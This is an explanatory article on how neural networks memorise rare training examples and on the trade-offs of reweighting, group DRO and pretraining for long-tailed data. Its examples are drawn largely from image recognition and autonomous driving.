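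Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so Feldman extends the theorem to groups of similar images, such as buses partly hidden behind a tree. Memorising one image then helps only to the extent that it changes the network's answers on others in the group. Feldman multiplies the extra error from not memorising by a factor for the strength of this effect. If memorising one picture teaches the network almost nothing about similar ones, the factor is small and the argument for memorisation is weak.

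### Testing the theory on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether this link exists in real networks. Measuring memorisation directly would mean leaving out each image in turn and retraining repeatedly, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 images. They instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and gave each network a random 70% of the training images. For each image, about 2,800 networks had trained on it and about 1,200 had not, so they could estimate memorisation by comparing the two groups' accuracy on that image. Comparing the same two groups on a test image estimates how much the training image affects accuracy on the test image.

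Feldman and Zhang also trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. About 32% of its training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. When they removed all of these images and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised images were thus more useful than average, even though they included the mislabelled ones, but the difference of 0.8 points is modest.

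On CIFAR-100, they searched for pairs in which a memorised training image clearly improved accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, had the following effect:

| CIFAR-100 test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy after the removal |
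|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Almost all of the drop in accuracy was on the 888 images, as the theory predicts. But Feldman and Zhang chose the pairs by looking at the test images, so a large drop on those images was expected. The result shows how concentrated the benefit of a memorised example can be, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy memorisation adds in general.

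The strongest influences, above 0.4, nearly always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same session. Such close matches happen to exist because of how people collected the dataset, and a car on a new road would not have them. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different sources. On MNIST, the easy handwritten-digit test, the same search found only 35 pairs, which fits the theory because the digits vary little and each has thousands of examples.

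### Why simpler models lose rare cases first

Developers often limit memorisation, either on purpose or as a side effect. Regularisation adds a term to the loss that penalises complexity, such as large weights. Compression removes weights or stores them less precisely so that a network can run on a small computer, such as one in a car. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the network, which protects the privacy of people whose medical records are in the training data.

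With regularisation, rare cases lose out because the penalty competes with the average loss. Suppose that learning a pattern lowers the loss by L on each of m examples but adds c to the complexity of the network. If λ is the strength of the penalty, learning the pattern is worthwhile only if

m × L / n > λ × c

A pattern with 10,000 examples easily passes this test. An exception with a single example brings a ten-thousandth of the benefit, but may add just as much complexity. Compression has a similar effect because it leaves less room in the network, and exceptions contribute least to the average loss. Feldman himself calls this account of regularisation and compression somewhat simplistic.

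He also calculated how the loss would differ between groups in the data if no example could have a memorisation score above 0.5. He assumed ten labels and a Zipf distribution of situations within each group.

| Group | Kinds of situation | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from limited memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
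| Small group | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| More varied group | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The same limit on memorisation increases error more than twice as much for the small group and the more varied group as for the large one. Feldman suggests that developers could reduce this difference by using weaker regularisation, compression or privacy protection for the groups whose error increases most.

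In private training at privacy level ε, changing one training label can multiply the probability of any prediction by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose ε is 1 and an example has ten possible labels that the rest of the data gives no clue about. A network that has seen one example of this kind can get the label right at most 27% of the time (e × 10%). With two examples the limit rises to 74%, and with three there is no limit. Privacy at this level therefore rules out learning an exception from one example but hardly restricts learning what occurs often.

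Early experiments supported this. Papernot and colleagues reported in 2017 that private training reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, and from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST. Those figures cover whole datasets, but Carlini and colleagues found that the images a private network gets wrong are mostly outliers or atypical examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that private training reduces accuracy more for poorly represented groups. Feldman reports that Hooker and colleagues later found that compressing a network also increases error most on atypical examples.

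More recent work hasn't removed the problem. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* and concluded that privacy methods which stop a network from memorising noise also discard valid rare examples. They also noted that memorising atypical examples can make a network easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input.

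### Rare example or wrong label?

A training set might contain one image of a person lying in the road and one of a bin bag, both labelled "pedestrian". Only the first label is correct, but both contradict what the network has learned from thousands of other images. Both examples therefore cause a high loss, and the network can fit either only by memorising it. If a developer cleans the data by deleting every example whose loss stays high, the correctly labelled image of the person will be deleted too.

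Feldman showed that memorising can be the best policy even when some labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels in the worked example above were wrong, remembering the once-seen examples would still reduce the error by 7.4 points, compared with 9.2 points when all the labels are right. Memorising helps as long as the label in the data is more likely to be correct than any other label.

That condition can fail when a good general rule already exists. Suppose there are two possible labels, a rule gives the right one in 99.5% of scenes of a certain type, the other 0.5% are true exceptions, and labellers mislabel 1% of scenes. A label that contradicts the rule is then correct only about a third of the time, so remembering it does more harm than good on average. If labellers mislabel only 0.1% of scenes, a contradicting label is correct about 83% of the time and is worth remembering. Correcting labels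 on common cases therefore helps with rare cases too.

These calculations weight all errors equally. If missing a person is much worse than braking for a bin bag, a developer might sensibly keep examples with only a one-in-three chance of being right.

According to Usynin and colleagues, training on either a useful exception or a wrongly labelled image strongly affects the network's answer for that image, but only the useful exception also improves its answers for other images. A developer can't measure that improvement without a second example of the same rare situation, which the developer lacks. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them clearly helped with a test image. Some of the others are probably useless or mislabelled, while some may show real situations that happened not to recur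 among the 10,000 test images.

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should distinguish between kinds of unusual examples. An example may belong to a rare class, such as wheelchairs in traffic data, be an atypical member of a common class, such as a pedestrian lying down, or have the wrong label. One of their tests for separating valid rare examples from outliers checks whether separately trained networks agree on the example. This test probably works less well for something that appears only once, because networks trained without it have little basis for agreement.

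Feldman's argument applies to a learner that has only the training data. A person who looks at the two photographs can tell at once which label is wrong, and a lidar scan or the next few seconds of video may also show it. Developers could therefore use memorisation scores to choose which images to check rather than which to delete. On CIFAR-100, they would have to review about 36% of the training set, and reviewing a similar share would be expensive for a fleet that records millions of scenes.

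### Is the conflict only partial?

In Feldman's model, the best possible learner gives the remembered answer in situations it has seen and uses the most likely general rule everywhere else, so learning rules does not conflict with remembering exceptions. A conflict arises only under additional conditions, such as a complexity penalty, a small network, a privacy guarantee or unreliable labels.

A network can lose some of its capacity to memorise random labels and still have enough to memorise the exceptions in real data. Arpit and colleagues used several kinds of regularisation to make networks worse at fitting random labels, and some of these methods hardly affected accuracy on real test images. They concluded that learning doesn't depend on memorisation, but Feldman's reply seems convincing. He argued that the networks must have memorised a great deal, because nearly all of them still fitted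 the real training labels almost perfectly while getting at most 78% of test images right. Only two of the methods left a noticeable share of the training data unfitted, and with those two, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

A more serious conflict arises when an exception looks very much like a common case. Remembering an exception changes the network's answers on similar inputs. This helps with similar exceptions, but it can also cause errors on ordinary cases that the general rule handled correctly. Feldman proved that simple linear classifiers can learn from single examples without this interference if each group of images is nearly unrelated to the others. Koopman's fixed and hand-held stop signs don't meet that condition, because the scenes look alike but require different responses.

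*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes language models that first memorised facts by rote and then generalised from them after further training on what the facts meant. It also cites earlier studies in which memorisation interfered with later training.

### Combining remembered exceptions

So far, a remembered example has helped only with new cases that closely resemble it. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (October 2025), Zhou, Ma and Ge asked whether a model could also combine several remembered exceptions in a situation it had never seen.

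Their theory covers a linear model, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the answer. A few features are common and many are rare, so most training examples contain one rare feature or none. The model can learn the common features from examples that contain no rare ones. If the common features in another example add up to 7 and the correct answer is 12, its one rare feature must contribute 5, so the model can learn that value from a single example. If it similarly learns that another rare feature contributes 3, it can handle both together, even though no training example contained the pair.

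When labels are noisy, the error on these combinations grows with the number of remembered features. It is roughly σ²t for noise of variance σ² and t features that each appeared once. The proof for noisy data also requires feature frequencies to fall faster than i^(−2), a lighter tail than Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume for driving. In simulations with a heavier tail, where frequencies fell only as 1/i, errors increased because rare features appeared together more often and were harder to separate.

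Zhou and colleagues then trained small neural networks to add up three handwritten digits. The training data also included ten unfamiliar handwritten characters, each of which stood for a number from 0 to 9 and appeared only once. Each test example contained two of these characters. Three networks processed each image separately before combining the results, and a fourth mixed the three images from its first layer. Zhou and colleagues trained each network with and without weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights.

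| Network | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images, simple sum | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate images, linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate images, two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images mixed from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Weight decay raised the training loss by no more than about 0.05 for any network. For the three networks that processed images separately, it increased the loss on new combinations to between 5 and 16 times its previous value. A developer who looked only at the average training loss would hardly have noticed that a network had lost the exceptions it had memorised. Without weight decay, the fourth network also fitted its training data almost perfectly but failed on the new combinations, so memorisation alone was not enough.

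The test was easier than real perception in that it used the same ten images of the unfamiliar characters that the networks had seen in training. It therefore measured whether they could recombine remembered pictures, not whether they could recognise a new drawing of the same character. Addition is also an unusually simple way to combine things. In Koopman's stop-sign example, the right response depends on whether a worker is holding the sign. A car cannot find this out by adding the effect of a worker to the effect of a sign. Zhou and colleagues note that memorisation can harm combinations when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to occur alongside something irrelevant.

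Remembered exceptions are most likely to help a network generalise when their labels are reliable and the network represents their parts separately, as Zheng and colleagues' networks apparently did with highway driving and passing obstacles. One remembered part can then help in many new scenes. Learning rules conflicts with remembering exceptions when the exception closely resembles a common case, when wrong labels outnumber true exceptions, or when a penalty or size limit lets the network learn only patterns that reduce the average loss.

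## What does giving rare cases more weight cost the common ones?

Rare examples barely affect the average loss, so an obvious remedy is to give each one more weight. A hypothetical detector that uses a single measurement shows how this can increase errors on common cases.

The measurement is a score for how much an object looks like a person. The scores of harmless objects, such as bin bags, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0,1) for short. People's scores follow N(2,1), and one object in 1,000 is a person. The detector reports a person whenever the score exceeds a threshold t. The best threshold is

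t = d/2 + ln((1 − p) / (w × p)) / d

Here d is the distance between the two means, p is the share of people, and w is the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed person. Minimising the average error means setting w to 1, which puts the threshold near 4.45. The detector then misses 99.3% of people, but its error rate is 0.0997%, slightly below the 0.1% of a detector that never reports anyone.

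Setting w to 999 gives the two classes equal weight, as if people were as common as harmless objects. The threshold then drops to 1, and the detector misses 15.9% of people and raises a false alarm for 15.9% of harmless objects. The table shows the result for a million objects, 1,000 of them people.

| Distance between means | Weight on a missed person | Threshold | People missed | False alarms |
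|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (average error) | 4.45 | 993 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 (square root of 999) | 2.73 | 766 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 999 (equal classes) | 1.00 | 159 | 158,500 |
| 6 | 1 (average error) | 4.15 | 32 | 17 |
| 6 | 999 (equal classes) | 3.00 | 1 | 1,350 |

In a car, a false alarm can cause needless braking. With the means 2 apart and the two classes weighted equally, the detector raises about 188 false alarms for every person it finds, and a car that relied on it would brake for nearly one harmless object in six. The weight of 999 is based only on how rare people are, but a sensible weight would depend on how much worse it is to miss a person than to brake for nothing.

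With the means 6 apart, equal weighting produces each kind of error at a rate of 0.13%. The threshold that minimizes average error misses 3.2% of people and raises 17 false alarms, whereas equal weighting with the poorer measurement missed more people and raised 158,500 false alarms. Better features, meaning measurements that separate the classes more clearly, reduce both kinds of error, while changing the weights reduces one kind by increasing the other.

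### Ways of adding weight

Class weighting multiplies the loss on each example by a number that is larger for rarer classes, usually the inverse of the class's frequency. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that, with unlimited data, this optimises balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. Developers often use a milder weight, such as the inverse of the square root of the frequency, which is the weight of 32 in the invented detector.

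Resampling has a similar aim but changes how often training uses each example, either by repeating rare examples or by leaving out common ones. *Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning* (Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues, 2026) warns that repetition can make a network overfit the few rare examples, while leaving out common ones discards useful information. It also describes a "seesaw effect", in which frequent and rare classes pull the network's shared weights in conflicting directions.

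Logit adjustment can correct a network after training. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and normally chooses the class with the highest one. The adjustment first changes each score:

adjusted score = score − τ × ln(class's share of the training data)

*Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applies logit adjustment to a dataset with 6,472 images of the most common snake species and 5 of the rarest. With τ = 1, the adjustment raises the rarest species' score by 7.2 relative to the most common one's, which multiplies the odds of the rarest over the most common by 1,294. A smaller τ compromises between average error and balanced error, as *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) describes.

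The correction follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of a class given an image is proportional to how well the image fits the class, multiplied by how common the class is. Dividing by the class's frequency leaves only the fit. In the invented detector, this moves the threshold from 4.45 to 1. But *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that the derivation assumes calibrated outputs, meaning that when the network gives a probability of 80%, it is right 80% of the time. If the network is overconfident, the correction puts the threshold in the wrong place.

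Balanced Softmax, which comes from *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2020), builds the correction into training. If n_c is the number of training examples in class c and s_c is its score, the loss uses the probability

P(class y) = n_y × e^(s_y) / (n_1 × e^(s_1) + n_2 × e^(s_2) + … + n_C × e^(s_C))

The counts already favour the common classes during training, so the network does not need to build that preference into its scores. When the network is in use, the software drops the counts and picks the class with the highest score.

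Classifier retraining trains the network's earlier layers, which turn an image into features, separately from its last layer, which turns features into scores. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) found that ordinary sampling, which keeps the data's imbalance, produced the best features. Developers could then freeze the earlier layers and retrain only the last one on balanced data. Other designs give frequent and rare classes separate branches of the network.

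### The exchange on image benchmarks

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues measured how much these corrections worsen performance on the frequent classes in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (July 2026). Their method, BS-cRT, first trains a whole network with Balanced Softmax. It then freezes everything except the last layer, which it retrains on batches with equal numbers of images from each selected class. The loss still uses the original class counts. Both stages use the same features, so any change in the second stage must come from the last layer.

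The experiments used long-tailed versions of standard image collections, with the classes in each divided into three groups by frequency. In the version of CIFAR-100 below, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest, and a rare class has at most 20. ImageNet-LT contains photographs of objects, and Places-LT photographs of scenes. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

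| Dataset | Training | All classes | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | Ordinary | 37.33 | 65.89 | 36.16 | 9.86 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Classifier retraining alone | 39.57 | 64.66 | 39.27 | 14.75 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Balanced Softmax | 40.73 | 61.85 | 40.42 | 19.91 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | BS-cRT | 41.07 | 57.16 | 40.99 | 25.06 |
| ImageNet-LT | Ordinary | 46.00 | 68.82 | 47.00 | 22.42 |
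| ImageNet-LT | Balanced Softmax | 51.01 | 63.56 | 51.39 | 38.21 |
| ImageNet-LT | BS-cRT | 49.37 | 54.49 | 48.51 | 45.13 |
| Places-LT | Ordinary | 21.41 | 39.23 | 18.51 | 6.58 |
| Places-LT | Balanced Softmax | 27.64 | 36.84 | 27.54 | 18.61 |
| Places-LT | BS-cRT | 28.38 | 26.24 | 30.54 | 28.39 |

On CIFAR-100-LT, the first correction, Balanced Softmax, gains 2.5 points of accuracy on rare classes for every point it loses on frequent ones. On ImageNet-LT, it gains 3. Retraining the last layer then gains 1.1 points per point lost on CIFAR-100-LT and 0.8 on ImageNet-LT, where overall accuracy falls by 1.6 points. On Places-LT, this retraining overcorrects, leaving the frequent classes with the lowest accuracy of the three groups.

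The column for all classes makes the trade-off look better than it would be in use. These test sets contain about as many images of rare classes as of frequent ones, but most cases in a car or a hospital come from the frequent classes. If 80% of real cases came from frequent classes, 17% from medium ones and 3% from rare ones, the accuracies on CIFAR-100-LT imply that overall accuracy would fall from 59.2% with ordinary training to 53.4% with BS-cRT. On the test set, it rises from 37.3% to 41.1%. A developer might still accept that loss if errors on the rare classes were much more harmful.

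Terven and colleagues also tested focal loss, which puts more weight on difficult examples by reducing the influence of those the network already classifies confidently. This did not have the same effect as putting more weight on rare examples. On CIFAR-100-LT, focal loss scored 7.34% on rare classes and 52.06% on frequent ones, both worse than ordinary training.

Synthetic boundary samples were originally meant to improve rare classes further. For each training image, the method picked the class that the network was most likely to confuse with the image's own. It then created an artificial point near the boundary between the two classes in the network's feature space, and trained the last layer to assign that point to the image's own class. In the first version, the required distance from the boundary was in the wrong units, and accuracy fell from about 40% to 24%. Correcting the units prevented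 this collapse, but rare-class accuracy was 20.70%, compared with 25.06% without the artificial points.

Terven and colleagues think this happened because the class most easily confused with a rare one is usually a frequent one. The artificial points therefore lay close to regions full of frequent examples and pulled the rare class's boundary in the wrong direction. When they chose the competing class at random, rare-class accuracy reached 26.09%, but they ran that test only once.

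Better training can apparently raise overall and rare-class scores together, so the trade-off in the table is not fixed. Terven and colleagues list a 2024 system, Decoupled Optimisation, that scores 60.4% overall and 52.2% on rare classes on ImageNet-LT, better than BS-cRT on both. The two systems differ in network and training, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Why weighting can stop working

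In the invented detector, a larger weight always lowers the threshold, but in a large neural network it may have no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected the answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the networks classified about the same share of new images as dogs regardless of the weights.

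A weight affects the outcome only if the network has to choose between errors. These networks could classify every training image correctly, so they had no such choice to make. They could still lower the loss by making their correct answers more confident. For a confident correct answer, the usual cross-entropy loss is about e^(−m), where m is the margin, the amount by which the right class's score beats the other's. Multiplying that loss by a weight w gives

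w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w. For a weight of 256, the reduction is about 5.5, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly matters when they reach 100. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis showed that weighting still changes the order in which a network learns. They trained small networks on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, the network separated all four digits by about step 70.

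In a simplified mathematical model, a network learns distinctions between common classes √R times as fast as distinctions between rare ones, where R is the ratio of common to rare examples. At R = 100, it learns the common distinctions ten times as fast. Weights based on the square root of frequency exactly cancel this difference. Training with or without these weights eventually reaches the same solution, so the effect of the weighting depends on when training stops.

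Removing common examples can reduce errors on rare ones when giving the rare ones more weight does not. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that making networks larger could increase errors on minority groups even as average accuracy improved. Giving the minority groups more weight did not fix this, but training on fewer majority examples did. When a network fits all its training data, its decision boundary depends on where the examples lie rather than how they are weighted, so removing examples can shift it.

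Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. If the loss falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially, a weight changes the margins by a constant factor rather than a constant amount, so its influence doesn't fade as margins grow. In their experiments, such a loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Weights would also keep some influence when driving data has contradictory labels, such as one driver merging and another waiting in the same situation, because no network can fit both perfectly.

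### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, chooses the weights during training. Developers first divide the training examples into groups. Training then minimises

worst-group loss = the largest of the groups' mean losses

At each stage of training, the group with the highest loss gets more weight, until another group has the highest loss. Training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, but using the trained model does not.

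*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this on two sets of photographs in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In CelebA, networks had to recognise blond hair, but only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. In Waterbirds, they had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one against land. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and "penalty" means the usual regularisation penalty on large weights.

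| Training | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, normal penalty | 94.8 | 41.1 | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Group DRO, normal penalty | 94.7 | 41.1 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 93.5 | 86.7 | 96.6 | 84.6 |

With the normal penalty, both ordinary training and group DRO fitted nearly every training image, including those in the worst group. Group DRO therefore had almost no loss left to redistribute, and it made no difference on CelebA. The strong penalty, about a thousand times the usual one for CelebA, prevented a perfect fit. Ordinary training then got only 40.4% of the rare group's training images right, while group DRO got 93.4% right. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

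Feldman's account of regularisation predicts the damage in the third row, since a complexity penalty first removes the patterns that contribute least to the average loss. In the fourth row, the same penalty comes with a large gain because the rare group now contributes as much to the loss as any other group. Limiting what a network can fit can therefore harm or help rare cases, depending on which loss the network is trained to minimise.

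With the strong penalty, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst CelebA group by 48.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points. If blond men were the worst group both with and without group DRO, and were as common in the test images as in the training images, 100,000 photographs would include about 850 of them. Group DRO would make about 420 fewer errors on those photographs and about 2,700 more on the rest, or six or seven new errors for each one it removed.

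A group with many wrong labels can also distort the method. Its loss stays high however well the network learns, so training keeps giving it more weight. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the network then either overfits the wrong labels or never reaches equal losses across the groups. Training on the average loss over all the data is less vulnerable, because a small group with bad labels has little influence on the average.

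### Overlap, limited capacity or too few examples

Overlap occurs when different kinds of object give the same measurements, as some people and some bin bags do in the invented detector. More examples would locate the threshold more precisely, and a larger network could calculate it more exactly, but neither could separate objects with identical scores. They can be separated only with new information, such as a lidar measurement or another second of video.

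A clue that misleads a network in rare cases often helps it in common ones. If most boats appear on water, a network that uses the background will do better on ordinary photographs and worse on boats on grass. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a family of regression models, a trade-off between relying less on such clues and keeping the error on ordinary test data low. Part of the added error on common cases therefore comes from giving up a clue that usually works.

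Limited capacity causes a conflict even between classes that don't overlap. The strongly regularised CelebA networks could not fit all groups at once, and the choice of loss determined which errors remained. The same kind of network fitted every group when trained with the normal regularisation penalty. A small network in a car could face the same limit.

Extra weight makes a network fit the rare cases in its training data, but the network can still fail on new ones, because a few examples may not show what the class looks like in general. In the Waterbirds experiment with group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with a difference of 1.0 point for the largest group.

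Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated this effect for retraining the last layer of a network. Their data resemble the invented detector's, with two normal distributions, but each example has many features. Let k be the number of features, m the number of rare examples and r the number of common examples for each rare one. With squared error as the loss, the weight that makes the error rates of the two classes equal is

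weight = r + (r − 1) × k / (2m − k)

With far more examples than features, this is r, the usual ratio of class frequencies. If one example in five is rare and there are as many rare examples as features, the formula gives a weight of 7 instead of 4. If there are at most half as many rare examples as features, no weight can make the two error rates equal.

Their formulas also give the error rates for that case, with the class means 4 apart:

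| Correction | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Discard common examples until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Weight of 7 on rare examples | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Equal weights and unlimited data | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Weighting reduces errors on the rare class by nearly 4 points and increases errors on the common class by about as much. The remaining 2.3% comes from overlap, while the other 3.2 points come from having too little data and would disappear with more examples. Discarding common examples hardly helps the rare class here and does much more harm to the common one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite for networks that fit all their training data, so developers should check whether a network does so before choosing between weighting and discarding.

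Stromberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained the last layer of a real network to recognise straight hair in CelebA photographs. With fewer examples, the best weight on the rarer class was larger.

When a class has only a few training images, those images are also likely to share irrelevant details. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mapped which parts of an image most influenced a network's answer. For a rare class such as speedboats, the network relied heavily on the sea around the boat, because the few training images had similar backgrounds. They then compared a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 with one trained on a long-tailed version. The two networks relied on similar regions for frequent classes but on quite different ones for rare classes.

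Giving the speedboat images more weight would also give more weight to the sea that appears in them. Wan and colleagues instead trained the network to attend to rare images as it would when checking for a similar frequent class, and report improvements on several benchmarks. This adds information about where objects usually are, which the rare examples alone did not provide.

Comparing training and test accuracy on the rare group helps to tell these causes apart. If the network does well on rare training examples but badly on new ones, it probably needs more varied examples. If it does badly on both, a developer can try a larger network, and then better sensors if that still fails on new data. Only accuracy on new data shows whether the larger network has solved the problem, because a large enough network can memorise training examples even when the classes overlap.

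### What large pretrained models change

Most of these experiments used networks trained only on the imbalanced data or on a modest collection of other images. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on an enormous general collection of data. CLIP, for example, was trained to match images from the internet with their captions, so it can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, without further training. *LIFT+* (2025) reports that CLIP used in this way beats most conventional methods for long-tailed data.

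The imbalance between frequent and rare classes can return when developers adapt a foundation model such as CLIP. When *LIFT+* added a new last layer to CLIP and trained only that layer on the long-tailed data, accuracy improved mostly on the frequent classes. With more careful adaptation, *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reaches 53.8% accuracy on the rare classes of Places-LT, 2.9 points more than the next-best method, while maintaining accuracy on the frequent ones. BS-cRT, which doesn't use a foundation model, reached 28.39% on the same rare classes.

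That comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods, because a class with only a few photographs in Places-LT may be common on the internet and therefore in the foundation model's training data. Pretraining eases the conflict between rare and common classes here by providing better features and many more examples, just as increasing the distance between the means from 2 to 6 eased it in the invented detector.

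The advantage shrinks when the rare classes need specialised knowledge. iNaturalist 2018 contains photographs of 8,142 species. According to *LIFT+*, CLIP recognises broad categories such as the kingdom well but identifies species poorly. *SciLT* (2026) found that adapting foundation models gave rare classes the largest gains on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT. On iNaturalist, however, overall accuracy improved only marginally, and accuracy on the frequent classes fell slightly compared with training from scratch.

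Pretraining probably helps with some rare driving cases more than others. Photographs of wheelchairs are common on the internet, so a pretrained model may recognise a wheelchair even if the fleet has seldom recorded one. The internet contains far less lidar data of fallen motorcyclists, so a model pretrained on photographs would help less with detecting them in lidar.

### Weighting a group requires finding it first

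Class weights can only help a rare situation if it has its own class. Suppose a set of scans contains 900 obvious tumours and 100 faint ones, all labelled "tumour". Doubling the weight of the class doubles the influence of both kinds, so the obvious tumours still count nine times as much in total as the faint ones. Likewise, giving more weight to the "person" class would not have specifically corrected the detector that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing.

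*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) named the problem of hidden stratification, in which a class contains unlabelled subgroups that the system handles differently. The study found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. The affected subgroups had some combination of low frequency, poor labels, subtle visual signs and misleading clues.

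It describes three ways to look for such subgroups. Experts can list subclasses in advance and label the test images with them, though they may miss ones they didn't expect. They can also examine the system's errors for recurring features. Or an algorithm can group similar images without labels, and people can then check whether accuracy differs between the groups.

More recent work still treats finding the groups as a separate, unsolved step. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) shows on artificial and real medical images that automatic subgroup discovery can expose systematic gaps in performance when subgroup labels are missing. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the information hospitals record most readily, such as a patient's age or sex, doesn't always match how a system fails. Applying Group DRO to those categories would protect the groups that are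 easy to define, but a failure on, say, one scanner's faint images could persist within every group.

Some methods reduce the need for group labels by giving more weight to examples that an initial network gets wrong. This can pick out a hidden subgroup, but it also picks out mislabelled images, because both can have high loss. Deleting high-loss examples removes valid exceptions for the same reason.

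Dividing the data more finely leaves too few examples in each group. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a road scene, such as rain, darkness or the presence of a construction worker, define 1,048,576 possible groups, and most would have few or no examples even in a large dataset. The worst-group loss then depends on groups with one or two examples each, where a single wrong label can decide which group gets the most weight. Reweighting has no effect on an empty group, because there is no loss to multiply.

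## Is it better to find or generate rare cases than to reweight them?

When the training data contain only two or three examples of a situation, a developer can search recorded driving for more or generate artificial ones. New examples add information about what the situation looks like, while giving the old ones more weight does not. Driving more miles also adds examples, but very slowly.

### The curse of rarity

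If an event happens once every M miles on average, a fleet must drive about 1,000 × M miles to record 1,000 examples of it. The last column below is based on 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's current pace.

| Event happens once every | Miles needed for 1,000 examples | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 10 million | 18 days |
| 1 million miles | 1 billion | 5 years |
| 100 million miles | 100 billion | 500 years |

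The last row is close to the rate of road deaths in the United States. *M4World* (2026), which describes a generator of driving videos, reports a less extreme case. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of a truck carrying large trees, whose branches hide nearly all of the truck's body from behind. Even at five clips in 200,000 hours, collecting 1,000 would take 40 million hours, or 1.2 billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

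Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous events are so rare, among so many combinations of weather, road and behaviour, that most data contain very little information about them. In their view, this is the main problem whether or not the events follow a long-tailed distribution. It gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from.

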